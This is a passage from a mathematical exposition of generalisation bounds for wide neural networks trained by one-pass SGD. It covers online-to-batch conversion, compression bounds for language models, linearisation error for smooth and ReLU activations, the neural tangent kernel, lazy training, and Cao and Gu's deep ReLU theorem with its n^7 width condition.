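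A separate test set of 10,000 examples would give a bound on the final network, with an extra term of about 0.012. The certificate requires no separate examples, but it includes the mistakes of the early iterates and applies to the average iterate. It can also be computed only after training, whereas the near-linear theory is meant to predict beforehand, from properties of the data, that the running loss will be small.

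### Language models trained for one epoch

Language models often see most of their training text only once, so their training resembles the one-pass setting. The recent generalisation bounds for them also use martingales, but in a different way. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) hold the final model fixed and build a martingale over the tokens, the word pieces that make up the text. Each step compares the model's loss on a token with its expected loss given the preceding text. This argument works for running text, where tokens are not independent.

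However, the final model depends on every token, so its losses on those tokens are biased estimates of its loss on unseen data. Finzi and colleagues correct for this with a union bound over all the models that training might have produced, with a smaller penalty for models that have a shorter compressed description. Their complexity term C is roughly the description length divided by the number of tokens. Earlier work used Azuma's inequality and had an error term of order √C. A Freedman-type inequality, with the variance estimated from the training data, reduces the leading term to order C.

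In a typical case with one parameter per 20 tokens and 3 bits per parameter, they estimate a gap of about 1.8 nats per token between training and expected loss. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The training loss is about 2 nats and random guessing gives 11, so the bound is informative but loose. It applies only to a compressed and slightly smoothed version of the model, and only to predicting the next token in contexts taken from the training text. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses shorter model descriptions in the same bound and certifies a gap of 0.26 nats for a 247-million-parameter model.

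The plain conversion would avoid the complexity term. Once smoothing has made the loss bounded, the average of the one-epoch training curve bounds the expected next-token loss, averaged over checkpoints. But developers deploy the final checkpoint, and the complexity term lets the bound cover it.

The running loss can also be used to measure a model's complexity. A sender transmits the training data piece by piece to a receiver who has the untrained network and the training code. The sender encodes each piece with the current model, and the receiver repeats the training, so the receiver ends up with both the data and the trained model. The total length of the message is the running loss. If the final model encoded the same data, the length would be only that model's training loss. The difference between the two lengths is approximately an upper bound on the information in the model, and it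 is also the algorithm's regret with its own final model as the comparator. For the Pythia language models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, Finzi and colleagues find that this gives a worse bound than counting parameters at 4 bits each. But the difference grows only like the square root of model size, and their fitted curves for the two methods cross between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

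In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that, for models that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected difference bounds the description length of the trained weights, and hence the generalisation gap. Its correlation with the measured gap is above 0.9 on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is useful for comparing models but doesn't make the bound numerically tight.

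### Costs and refinements

The risk bound from the conversion can be no better than the regret bound it starts from, and regret is sometimes harder to control than risk. Logistic regression with d weights is the best-studied case. Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2020), in *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression*, note that a factor of ln n in the regret is unavoidable against arbitrary sequences. After conversion, the excess risk over the best comparator is of order d(ln n)/n, where ln n is about 9 at n = 10,000. The logarithm is not needed when the examples are independent. Mourtada and Gaïffas reached d/n in 2022 with a direct statistical method, as Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026) acknowledge when discussing their own online method in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*. The d/n bound depends less favourably on other quantities, such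 as the size of the comparator.

Rates of 1/n are also harder to obtain with high probability than in expectation. The best online methods for logistic regression predict with a mixture of many weight vectors, which can do better than any single weight vector it is compared with. Its excess risk is therefore negative on some training sets. In the expectation, these negative values can cancel large positive ones, while a real chance of large excess risk remains. Van der Hoeven and colleagues cite Audibert's proof that one standard mixture method achieves 1/n in expectation but only 1/√n with high probability.

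Because of this difficulty, a high-probability conversion published in *Logistic Regression* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2018) later turned out to be incorrect. Van der Hoeven and colleagues give a valid one by running the algorithm on a modified loss, whose curvature offsets the random fluctuations. The 1/√n bounds for wide networks are unaffected, because their fluctuation term is already of the same order as the regret.

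Another refinement changes where the algorithm computes its gradients. In the standard conversion for convex losses, the algorithm computes a gradient at each iterate and outputs the average of the iterates. In 2019, Cutkosky proposed computing each gradient at the running average instead. The average moves by only about 1/t at step t, so successive gradients are similar. The output is then the last point where the algorithm computed a gradient, and it has a guarantee that the standard conversion does not provide for its last point.

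The benefit is largest for a smooth convex function with exact gradients, where the best possible error after T steps is of order 1/T². The standard conversion has not been shown to reach this rate. Cutkosky's version came close by using online algorithms that predict the next gradient, and later work reached it. Yan, Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality*, build the prediction into the conversion itself, so that plain online gradient descent reaches 1/T². These results assume that the loss is convex in the weights, but a neural network's loss is at best approximately convex, and only near initialisation.

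## Why a wide network is almost linear near its starting weights

The loss of a wide network is almost convex near the starting weights because the network's output is almost linear in the weights there. The width required depends mainly on the activation function and on how evenly the weights' movement is spread across neurons. A network with one hidden layer shows both effects, and analysing it takes little more than Taylor's theorem and some counting.

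### Small movements that add up

Take a hidden layer of m neurons and let

f(W, x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ σ(wₛ·x).

Neuron s has the weight vector wₛ, and W denotes all m weight vectors. The starting vectors wₛ⁰ have independent standard Gaussian entries. Each output sign aₛ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and stays fixed during training. According to the *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, training only the inner weights gives about the simplest model that is still non-convex. Ji and Telgarsky analyse the same network.

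For ReLU, this is the earlier network with its weights rescaled. Since σ(cz) = cσ(z) for positive c, we can move the scale of the weights outside the activation. A network with a factor √m in front and weights of size 1/√m is therefore equivalent to one with a factor 1/√m in front and weights of order one.

The gradient of f with respect to wₛ is (1/√m) aₛ σ′(wₛ·x) x. For ReLU and a unit vector x, its length is at most 1/√m. About half the neurons are active at the start (wₛ·x is positive), and only these have a non-zero gradient. The squared length of the whole gradient is therefore about (m/2) · (1/m) = 1/2, so its length is about 0.71 at any width.

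If the weights move a distance R = 1 along the gradient, the output rises by about 0.71, but each active neuron's weight vector moves only √(2/m), which is 0.014 for m = 10,000. If the inputs have 100 coordinates, that vector has length about 10, so it changes by roughly 0.14%.

These small changes are enough because they all push the output in the same direction. At the start, the m terms of the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of order √m, which the factor 1/√m reduces to order one. Each active neuron's weights then move in the direction aₛx, so the neuron's term rises by √(2/m) whether aₛ is positive or negative. These m/2 increases add up to about √(m/2), the same order as the initial sum.

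Although each neuron barely moves, the total distance the weights move cannot shrink to zero as the width grows. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, point out that this distance is at least the required change in output divided by the largest gradient norm. If the output at x has to rise from 0 to 1 and the gradient norm never exceeds 1, then R is at least 1. A proof of near-linearity must therefore cover a region whose radius stays of order one.

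### Smooth activations

Let σ have a second derivative that never exceeds B in size. For tanh, B is about 0.77. Taylor's theorem says that replacing σ by its tangent line at a introduces an error of at most B(b − a)²/2 at b. For neuron s, a = wₛ⁰·x and b = wₛ·x, which differ by at most ‖wₛ − wₛ⁰‖. Adding up the neurons gives

linearisation error ≤ (1/√m) Σₛ B‖wₛ − wₛ⁰‖²/2 = BR²/(2√m).

If every neuron moves R/√m, each contributes a first-order change of size R/√m and a second-order error of size R²/m. The output sums these over the m neurons and multiplies by 1/√m, so the first-order changes total order R and the second-order errors total only order R²/√m.

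With R = 1 and constants dropped, an error of 0.01 requires m to be about 10⁴. This bound holds between any two weight vectors a distance R apart, so it does not depend on random initialisation, unlike the corresponding bound for networks with several layers of smooth activations.

### ReLU: counting the neurons that flip

ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so the same proof does not apply. A crude estimate that does not use the randomness of the initial weights bounds the error by the length of W, which is about 1,000 for m = 10,000 and 100 input coordinates.

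A better approach uses the fact that ReLU is linear on each side of its kink. If wₛ·x has the same sign before and after the weights move, neuron s contributes no error. If the sign flips, the neuron's true output and its linear prediction differ by |wₛ·x|. Because wₛ·x has crossed zero, this difference is at most |wₛ·x − wₛ⁰·x|, which is at most ‖wₛ − wₛ⁰‖.

Let k be the number of flipped neurons. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the distances they moved add up to at most √k · R, so

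linearisation error ≤ R √(k/m).

It remains to bound k. Choose a threshold r. A neuron can flip only if it started within r of its kink or moved by at least r:

- At the start, wₛ⁰·x is a standard Gaussian number, so it lies between −r and r with probability at most r. About rm neurons at most start that close to the kink.
- The squared movements add up to at most R², so no more than R²/r² neurons can have moved by r or more.

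Raising r increases the first number and lowers the second. They are equal at r = R^(2/3) m^(−1/3), where each is m^(2/3) R^(2/3). Hence k is at most about 2 m^(2/3) R^(2/3), and the error is of order

R · √(R^(2/3) m^(−1/3)) = R^(4/3) m^(−1/6).

The lecture notes also account for random fluctuations in the number of neurons near the kink. For a fixed input, with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the error of the linear approximation is at most (2R^(4/3) + R ln(1/δ)^(1/4)) / m^(1/6) for every W within distance R of the start. Replacing δ by δ/n makes the bound hold for all n training inputs at once. The regret argument needs a linear approximation around any W in the region, because it compares an iterate with a comparator and neither is the starting point. The same count of neurons bounds the error of this approximation to the same order, with constants up to three times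 as large.

With R = 1 and constants dropped, an error of 0.01 now requires m = 10¹². At that width, about 10⁸ neurons can flip, or one in 10,000.

Some movements of the weights do cause an error this large. Suppose we know x and push each of the roughly 10⁸ neurons within 10⁻⁴ of their kinks across by about 10⁻⁴. The squared distances add up to 10⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 1, so R = 1. Each flipped neuron can contribute an error of about 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰, and 10⁸ of these make 0.01. Some errors would cancel because of the signs aₛ, but we can avoid this by choosing only neurons with the same sign, which reduces the total error by at most a constant factor. Therefore, no proof that uses only the total length of the movement can improve the rate m^(−1/6).

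### When the neurons share the movement evenly

Suppose that no neuron moves more than R/√m. Then only neurons that started within R/√m of their kinks can flip, and there are about R√m of these. Each contributes at most (1/√m) · (R/√m) = R/m, so the error is of order

R√m · R/m = R²/√m,

the same as for a smooth activation. With R = 1 and m = 10⁴, typically about 80 neurons start close enough to flip. Each adds at most 0.0001, so the error is at most about 0.008.

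| Activation and movement | Linearisation error | Width for error 0.01, R = 1 | Width for error 0.01, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, any movement | R²/√m | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| ReLU, any movement | R^(4/3) m^(−1/6) | 10¹² | 10²⁰ |
| ReLU, at most R/√m per neuron | R²/√m | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |

SGD tends to spread the movement evenly across neurons because each neuron's share of the gradient has length at most 1/√m. One update with step size η moves a neuron by at most η/√m times the slope of the loss. Over all updates, a neuron therefore moves by at most S/√m, where S is the sum of η times these slopes. S replaces R here and can be much larger than the net distance travelled, so an even spread helps only if S stays small.

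Ji and Telgarsky study gradient descent with the logistic loss on a fixed training set. They prove that if some evenly spread function of the gradient features separates the classes with margin γ, then no neuron moves more than 1/(γ²√m) from its starting weights, up to logarithmic factors.

The comparator must also be spread evenly across the neurons, because the linear approximation has to hold at the comparator. Ji and Telgarsky construct one in which each neuron's share has length at most 1/√m. Cao and Gu allow any comparator within distance R, including one that moves only the neurons near their kinks, so they have to use the worst-case rate.

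### Flips in deep ReLU networks

In a deep network, a flipped neuron changes the input to the next layer and may cause more flips there. Cao and Gu bound this effect with lemmas from earlier work on training deep networks. Their calculation uses the original units, in which a hidden layer's output vector has length about 1 and each neuron's input has size about 1/√m.

Suppose the weights of each layer move by at most ω. In the first layer, the change in the vector of neuron inputs then has norm at most ω. For any t > 0, a neuron flips only if its input started within t/√m of zero or changed by at least t/√m. About tm neurons meet the first condition, and at most mω²/t² meet the second. Choosing t = ω^(2/3) makes both numbers ω^(2/3)m. For ω = R/√m, this is m^(2/3) R^(2/3), the same count as in the two-layer network.

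The second layer receives a slightly changed input, and its own weights have moved too, so some of its neurons flip as well. This disturbance could grow at every layer. A large square matrix of Gaussian numbers with variance 2/m can stretch some vectors by a factor of about 2.8, so ten layers of worst-case stretching would multiply the disturbance by more than 30,000.

However, a random matrix stretches most vectors much less than this, and ReLU then removes about half of the squared length. The proof extends this argument to products of many layers and to activation patterns with a limited number of flipped neurons. The change in each layer's output is then at most of order L^(5/2) ω √(log m), and each layer has at most order L ω^(2/3) m flipped neurons. Both bounds grow polynomially with the depth L, not exponentially.

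The flips also change the gradient, which passes backwards through the active neurons of each layer. The output weights have similar sizes, so a fraction ω^(2/3) of them has a norm about ω^(1/3) times that of the full set. Flipping that fraction of the neurons therefore causes a relative change in the gradient of order ω^(1/3), ignoring factors of depth and log m. Multiplying the change in the gradient by the distance moved gives the linearisation error.

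The result is Cao and Gu's Lemma 4.1. Let ω be at most a small constant times L⁻⁶ (log m)^(−3/2). With high probability over the starting weights, for every training input x and every pair W, W′ whose layers are each within ω of the start,

|f(W′, x) − f(W, x) − ⟨∇f(W, x), W′ − W⟩| ≤ C ω^(1/3) L² √(m log m) · Σₗ ‖W′⁽ˡ⁾ − W⁽ˡ⁾‖,

where C is a constant and the sum runs over all layers but the last.

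The factor √m on the right only reflects the original units, in which the weights move R/√m. Substituting ω = R/√m turns ω^(1/3) into R^(1/3) m^(−1/6), and the sum over layers is at most of order LR/√m, which cancels the √m. The error is therefore of order

L³ √(log m) · R^(4/3) m^(−1/6).

Apart from the factors of depth and a logarithm, this is the two-layer bound. The lemma allows R to grow almost as fast as √m, but the error is below ε only if R is at most about ε^(3/4) m^(1/8), ignoring depth and logarithms. The eighth root in the earlier discussion of how far the iterates may travel comes from this condition. Doubling L multiplies the error bound by 8, and bringing the bound back to its previous value requires a width 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as large.

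The better rate in m still holds for deep networks with smooth activations. Zhou and colleagues bound the second derivatives throughout a neighbourhood of the starting weights and obtain a linearisation error that shrinks like 1/√m for a fixed length of training. However, their constant grows exponentially with depth, whereas the ReLU bound grows only like L³.

### Tangent features and the neural tangent kernel

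The linear function that approximates the network is

f(W⁰, x) + ⟨φ(x), W − W⁰⟩, where φ(x) = ∇f(W⁰, x).

The vector φ(x) contains the tangent features of x. The random starting weights fix these features, and training changes only their coefficients. In the two-layer ReLU network, φ(x) consists of m blocks, one for each neuron. Block s is aₛx/√m if neuron s is active on x at the start, and zero otherwise.

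The switching makes the features non-linear in x, so the approximation can be a complicated function of x even though it is linear in the weights. If we instead expanded a network with a smooth activation around W = 0, every block would be the same multiple of x, up to sign, and the approximation would be linear in x too.

How one SGD step on an example (x′, y′) affects the prediction at x depends on the inner product of the two feature vectors. The step moves the weights by −η ℓ′(z′) y′ φ(x′), where z′ is y′ times the current output at x′. In the linear model, the prediction at x therefore changes by

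−η ℓ′(z′) y′ ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩.

For the two-layer network this inner product is

⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ = (x·x′) · (1/m) Σₛ σ′(wₛ⁰·x) σ′(wₛ⁰·x′).

The sum divided by m is an average of m independent random terms, so it approaches its expected value as m grows. The limit is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. With ReLU, the average is the fraction of neurons active on both inputs. If the inputs are unit vectors at an angle θ, this fraction tends to (π − θ)/(2π), and the kernel is

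k(x, x′) = cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π).

The kernel equals 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0 for perpendicular inputs. A small step on one example therefore moves the prediction at an input 60 degrees away by a third as much as at the example itself, and does not change the prediction at a perpendicular input. At m = 10,000, the random fluctuation in the kernel at 60 degrees is only about 0.002.

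Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the name and established the limit for deep networks, whose kernel is a sum of one such inner product per layer. They also proved, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) describes it, that as the widths go to infinity, the kernel of a network trained by gradient descent converges to the same fixed limit at every time up to some bound T, so the features of an infinitely wide network do not change during training. The original proof let the layers' widths go to infinity one after another, and Cao and Gu credit Yang with a later version in which they grow together.

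The theorem is about a limit, so it does not give the width an actual network needs. The bounds of order m^(−1/6) and m^(−1/2) above do so for the linearisation error. For deep networks with smooth activations, Zhou and colleagues prove that the kernel at initialisation is within order m^(−1/2) of its limit for all pairs of inputs at once, and compare this with an earlier rate of about m^(−1/6) for deep ReLU networks.

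A model that is linear in fixed features can still represent a wide range of functions. The lecture notes show that if the inputs have one constant coordinate, functions built from the two-layer kernel can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Jacot and colleagues' results imply that if no two inputs in a finite training set are parallel, the matrix of kernel values is positive definite, so the limiting linear model can fit any labels, including random ones. Neither result limits the distance R that the weights must move, so the tangent reference class needs a bound on R.

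### Why the second derivatives are small

Liu and colleagues explain near-linearity through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. By Taylor's theorem, the linearisation error within distance R of the starting weights is at most R²/2 times the largest spectral norm of the Hessian in that region. (The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.) If the Hessian's norm is small throughout the region, the tangent kernel also changes little. The kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights.

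In the two-layer network with a smooth activation, each neuron has its own term in the sum, so second derivatives that mix two neurons are zero. If x is a single number, the Hessian is diagonal with entries (1/√m) aₛ σ″(wₛx) x², and its spectral norm is the largest entry in absolute value, which is of order 1/√m. The gradient also has m entries of order 1/√m, but its length is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is of order one. Liu and colleagues extend the comparison to deep networks with smooth activations, where the bound on the Hessian depends partly on the largest influence any single neuron has on the output, and the size of the gradient depends on the combined influence of all neurons.

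Width alone does not guarantee a small Hessian. Suppose that we apply a curved function g to the output of a wide network. The Hessian of g(f) is

g″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + g′(f) · (Hessian of f).

The second term vanishes as the width grows, but the first term has norm |g″(f)| · ‖∇f‖², which remains of order one. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network generally causes a similar problem, even without an activation function of its own. If all information passes through a single number, changing that number by order one also changes how the output depends on the later weights.

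If g is a convex loss, the first term in the formula never curves the loss downwards, so it doesn't stop the loss from being almost convex. Gradient descent can also succeed without near-linearity. Liu and colleagues construct wide networks with a nonlinear output that gradient descent provably trains, even though the networks' tangent kernels change substantially during training.

### The role of scaling

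The factor 1/√m in front of the network matters as much as the width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) shows that almost any smooth model, large or small, behaves linearly during training if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant α. The paper calls this lazy training.

A model with a single weight illustrates the effect. Suppose f(w) = α(w² − 1) and training moves w from 1, where the output is 0, until the output is 1. With α = 1, the weight moves to 1.414, where the linear approximation gives 0.828, an error of 0.172. With α = 100, the weight moves only to 1.005 and the error is 0.0025. Multiplying the output by α reduces the distance the weight moves by about the same factor. The first-order change therefore stays near 1, while the second-order term, α(w − 1)², shrinks like 1/α.

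For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues express the condition as a single number,

κ = (distance of the initial output from the target) × ‖Hessian‖ / ‖gradient‖²,

which should be much less than 1. The weights must move about the distance to the target divided by the gradient norm. Over that journey, the gradient changes by up to that distance times the Hessian norm. The number κ is this change relative to the gradient itself.

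We can apply the criterion to the two-layer network with a general factor α in front in place of 1/√m. The initial output is of order α√m, so its distance from a target of order one is at most of order 1 + α√m. The Hessian norm is of order α and the squared gradient norm of order α²m. Hence

κ is of order (1 + α√m) · α/(α²m) = 1/(αm) + 1/√m,

which agrees with the bound that Chizat and colleagues prove. Greater width makes the model linear only if αm also grows. With α = 1/√m it does, and κ is of order 1/√m. With α = 1/m, the first term stays at 1 however wide the network is.

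| Factor in front | Movement per neuron that changes the output by order one | Total distance | Second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | 1/√m | order one | 1/√m |
| 1/m | order one | √m | order one |

With the factor 1/m, known as mean-field scaling, every neuron has to move a distance of order one, so the features change during training. As the width grows, training approaches a limit described by a partial differential equation rather than a fixed kernel. Two networks of the same large width can therefore behave quite differently because of a normalising constant. Starting with larger weights has a similar effect to increasing α, because multiplying all the initial weights of a q-layer ReLU network without bias terms by λ multiplies its output by λ^q.

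Liu and colleagues argue that rescaling does not explain the NTK results. Multiplying the output by α amounts to dividing the targets by α, which makes κ small by bringing the targets close to an initial output of zero. In the networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, the initial output and its distance from the targets are both typically of order one. Their κ is small because the Hessian is small relative to the squared gradient, and this ratio shrinks as width grows.

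The scaling still matters, although this is a fair description of how the two mechanisms differ. The ratio of the Hessian norm to the squared gradient norm is 1/(αm), which stays at 1 under mean-field scaling. The bounds for wide networks therefore depend on the convention used by Cao and Gu and in the other NTK analyses, in which the gradient keeps the same size in rescaled units as the width grows.

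## The theorem for deep ReLU networks, assembled

Near-linearity, the regret bound and online-to-batch conversion together give a bound on the error rate of a deep ReLU network trained by one-pass SGD. This bound, Cao and Gu's Theorem 3.3, holds for any distribution of labelled unit vectors.

### The statement

Write W₁ for the random starting weights. The tangent reference class of radius R contains every function of the form

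F(x) = f(W₁, x) + ⟨∇f(W₁, x), V⟩, with ‖V⁽ˡ⁾‖ ≤ R/√m in each layer l.

Cao and Gu call it the neural tangent random feature class. V is the displacement of the weights from their starting values, and the limit R/√m becomes R in rescaled units. The limit applies to each layer separately, so the total rescaled displacement can reach √L · R.

The theorem holds for any R > 0 and any δ up to 1/e. It requires a width of order n⁷ log(1/δ), times a polynomial in R and L and some logarithmic factors. The step size is κR/(m√n), where κ is a small constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

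average error rate of W₁, …, Wₙ ≤ min_F (4/n) Σₜ ℓ(yₜF(xₜ)) + O(LR/√n + √(log(1/δ)/n)),

where F ranges over the reference class. The left-hand side is also the expected error rate of the iterate that the algorithm draws at random. Cao and Gu attribute the probability to the starting weights alone, but their proof also uses the random draw of the examples, so 1 − δ has to cover both.

The minimum over F measures how well the best function in the class fits the training labels. The term LR/√n comes from letting that function lie up to R from the initialisation, and the remaining term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. None of the three terms contains m, so widening the network beyond the threshold does not weaken the bound.

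Raising R enlarges the class, which lowers the training loss of its best function but increases LR/√n. With L = 5 and n = 10,000, LR/√n is 0.05 for R = 1 and 0.5 for R = 10. The proof multiplies this term by 1 + 12/√(2ν), where ν is a small, unspecified constant. Even ν = 1 would make this factor about 9.5 and raise the 0.05 to 0.47, which is barely better than guessing. R has to be chosen before training because the step size depends on it, but one can try several values by dividing δ among them.

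The factor 4 on the training loss makes the theorem most useful when the labels are nearly noise-free. If each label is wrong with probability 3%, whatever the input, no predictor has a risk below about 0.135. Four times that is 0.54, although the best possible error rate is 3%. A function in the class can do better on the training set only by fitting the noise, which generally takes a large R.

### From near-linearity to a small running loss

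The proof starts from Lemma 4.1, the linearisation bound for deep ReLU networks, and uses the original units, in which a distance ω corresponds to ω√m after rescaling. Take two weight vectors W and W′ whose layers all lie within ω of the start. Let z = yₜf(W, xₜ) and z′ = yₜf(W′, xₜ). Since the logistic loss is convex,

ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z) ≥ ℓ′(z)(z′ − z).

By Lemma 4.1, z′ − z equals yₜ⟨∇f(W, xₜ), W′ − W⟩ plus an error e no larger than the linearisation error. The chain rule turns ℓ′(z) yₜ ∇f(W, xₜ) into the gradient of the loss, so

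ℓₜ(W′) ≥ ℓₜ(W) + ⟨∇ℓₜ(W), W′ − W⟩ − |ℓ′(z)| · |e|.

The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, so the linearisation error itself can serve as the allowance ε. This is Lemma 4.2. Ignoring depth and logarithms, the linearisation error is of order ω^(4/3) √m, which is at most ε if

ω ≤ m^(−3/8) ε^(3/4).

Cao and Gu prove by induction that every iterate lies within ω of the start, as the regret argument requires. If W₁, …, Wₜ are in this region, the gradient at each has norm of order √m in every layer. Each step then moves a layer by at most order η√m, so after at most n steps Wₜ₊₁ lies within order ηn√m of the start. For η = κR/(m√n), this distance is of order R√n/√m, which is below ω if the network is wide enough.

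Lemma 4.3 then applies the regret bound for almost convex losses. In rescaled units, each layer contributes at most R² to the squared distance between the start and the comparator, and a constant to the squared gradient norm. With L layers, D is at most √L · R and G is of order √L, so the regret bound DG√n is of order LR√n. This is the origin of the factor L in the theorem. Setting ε to order LR/√n gives

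Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ) ≤ Σₜ ℓₜ(W*) + 3nε

for every comparator W* within R/√m of the start in each layer.

### From running loss to error rate

The next step bounds the number of mistakes during the run. Cao and Gu use the inequality 1{z ≤ 0} ≤ 4ℓ(z), where the left-hand side is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the number of mistakes is at most four times the total logistic loss. The smaller factor of 1.44 derived earlier would also work, and would give 0.19 instead of 0.54 in the example with 3% label noise.

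The error count is also bounded, as the conversion requires. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error rate of the iterates exceeds the fraction of mistakes during the run by at most √(2 log(1/δ)/n). The theorem does not cover the last iterate, but Cao and Gu suggest adapting later results on SGD to do so.

The comparator is still a neural network, with weights W*. Its linearisation around the initialisation belongs to the tangent reference class, and every member of that class is the linearisation of a network with some weights W*. Because the logistic loss is 1-Lipschitz, replacing the network by its linearisation changes each loss by at most the linearisation error, which is of order L³ R^(4/3) m^(−1/6) up to logarithms. A width of order L¹² R² n³ reduces this error to LR/√n, and the theorem follows.

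Lemma 4.1 guarantees near-linearity only at the n training inputs. The network might be far from linear elsewhere on the sphere, but the generalisation bound still holds because the regret bound involves only losses on training examples and the online-to-batch conversion does not rely on near-linearity.

### Where the seventh power comes from

The width condition follows from comparing the size of the almost convex region with the distance the iterates might travel. Take R = 1 and ignore constants, depth and logarithms. The region has radius m^(−3/8) ε^(3/4), and ε must be about 1/√n for the theorem's rate, so the radius is m^(−3/8) n^(−3/8). The step lengths add up to √n/√m. The iterates are certain to stay in the region if

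√n · m^(−1/2) ≤ m^(−3/8) n^(−3/8), or m^(1/8) ≥ n^(7/8),

which means m ≥ n⁷. For n = 10,000 the width has to be about 10²⁸, and a weight matrix between two hidden layers would have 10⁵⁶ entries. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the required width by 128.

If the iterates moved only a distance of order R in rescaled units, the same calculation would give n³, which is also what replacing the comparator requires. The other four powers of n come from summing the step lengths.

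Depth increases the required width further. Multiplying out the conditions in the proof gives a width of order L⁴² R² n⁷. The proof merges two separate upper limits on ω into a single product, and keeping them apart reduces L⁴² to L¹².

The main objection to Cao and Gu's NeurIPS submission was the network width the theorem requires. One reviewer called the requirement "very stringent, and not realistic", but praised the simplicity of the proofs and raised the rating from 6 to 8 after the authors replied. The meta-review records the same objection but recommends acceptance, describing the bound as more general and sharper than many existing ones. The published theorem still requires a width of order n⁷, and Cao and Gu describe weakening this condition as important future work. The condition is sufficient for the proof, but it doesn't show that narrower networks fail.

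### The kernel form of the bound

Theorem 3.3 does not specify how large R must be for the reference class to fit the labels. Corollary 3.10 does so using the neural tangent kernel. Let Θ be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, with contributions from all layers. Θ is invertible if no two inputs are parallel.

Choose a target ỹᵢ for each example with the same sign as its label and size at least 1, so that ỹᵢyᵢ ≥ 1. A wide network has far more weights than examples, so many displacements V produce these targets exactly. In rescaled units and in the limit of large width, the shortest one has length

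√(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ).

Two adjustments make the logistic loss small. The targets must outweigh the network's initial outputs, which are random numbers of order one, and they must be large enough to bring each loss down to 1/√n. For n = 10,000, a loss of 0.01 requires z = 4.6, and the largest initial output is typically around 4. Multiplying the targets by about 9 is therefore enough. This factor grows only logarithmically with n. Setting R to the resulting length gives, up to logarithmic factors,

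average error rate ≤ L · min_ỹ √(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n).

The minimum of √(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ) is 1/γ, where γ is the margin. The margin is the largest number such that some unit-length V satisfies yᵢ⟨φ(xᵢ), V⟩ ≥ γ for every example, where φ(x) denotes the rescaled tangent features. Dividing this V by γ gives a displacement of length 1/γ that produces targets of size at least 1, and no shorter displacement can do so. The bound is therefore of order L/(γ√n).

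Two training examples are enough to show how the labels affect yᵀΘ⁻¹y. The two-layer kernel for first-layer training is 1/2 for identical inputs and about 0.465 for inputs 10 degrees apart. For two inputs at that angle, yᵀΘ⁻¹y is 2/(0.5 + 0.465), or about 2.1, if their labels agree, and 2/(0.5 − 0.465), or about 57, if they differ. The weights must move much further to give opposite labels to nearly identical inputs. At 60 degrees, yᵀΘ⁻¹y only rises from 3 to 6 when the labels differ.

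For n examples, the same quantity is a sum over the eigenvectors vᵢ of Θ, with eigenvalues λᵢ:

yᵀΘ⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ.

It is small if the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, computed the projections of the labels onto the eigenvectors for pairs of classes from the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR. The true labels aligned well with the leading eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them.

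Coin-flip labels make the kernel bound vacuous, as they should. Averaged over such labels, yᵀΘ⁻¹y equals the sum of 1/λᵢ over the eigenvalues λᵢ of Θ. These eigenvalues average (L + 1)/2, so the sum is at least 2n/(L + 1). For L = 5, the root-mean-square value of L√(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n) is at least about 2.9, even without the logarithmic factors. A poster by Cao and Gu calls data "good" when the minimum over ỹ stays of order one up to logarithms, so that the bound shrinks like 1/√n.

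Arora and colleagues show that some simple rules come close to this ideal. If the targets are a linear function β·x, the corresponding quantity for their two-layer kernel is at most 3‖β‖ for any number of examples. Suppose a unit vector β classifies every example correctly with |β·x| ≥ 0.1. The targets 10β·x then have size at least 1, and the quantity is at most 30. Dividing by √n gives 0.3 for 10,000 examples and 0.03 for a million. Arora and colleagues prove similar bounds for even powers of β·x and for sums of such functions.

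Unlike the theorem, the corollary gives no explicit width threshold. It relies on the infinite-width limit of the kernel, so we know only that the threshold depends on δ, L, n and the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of Θ. The corollary also assumes that λ₀ is positive. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, object to this kind of assumption because λ₀ tends to zero as the training set grows. In the corollary, λ₀ affects the width but does not appear in the error bound.

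The other gap is that Cao and Gu set the step size in proportion to the minimum over ỹ, which depends on the whole training set. Every iterate then depends on examples SGD has not yet processed, which the conversion does not allow. They do not discuss this in the proof, but one can fix it by choosing a list of step sizes in advance, each twice the one before, applying Theorem 3.3 to all of them with a union bound, and using the one closest to the desired value.

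### The calculation on handwritten digits

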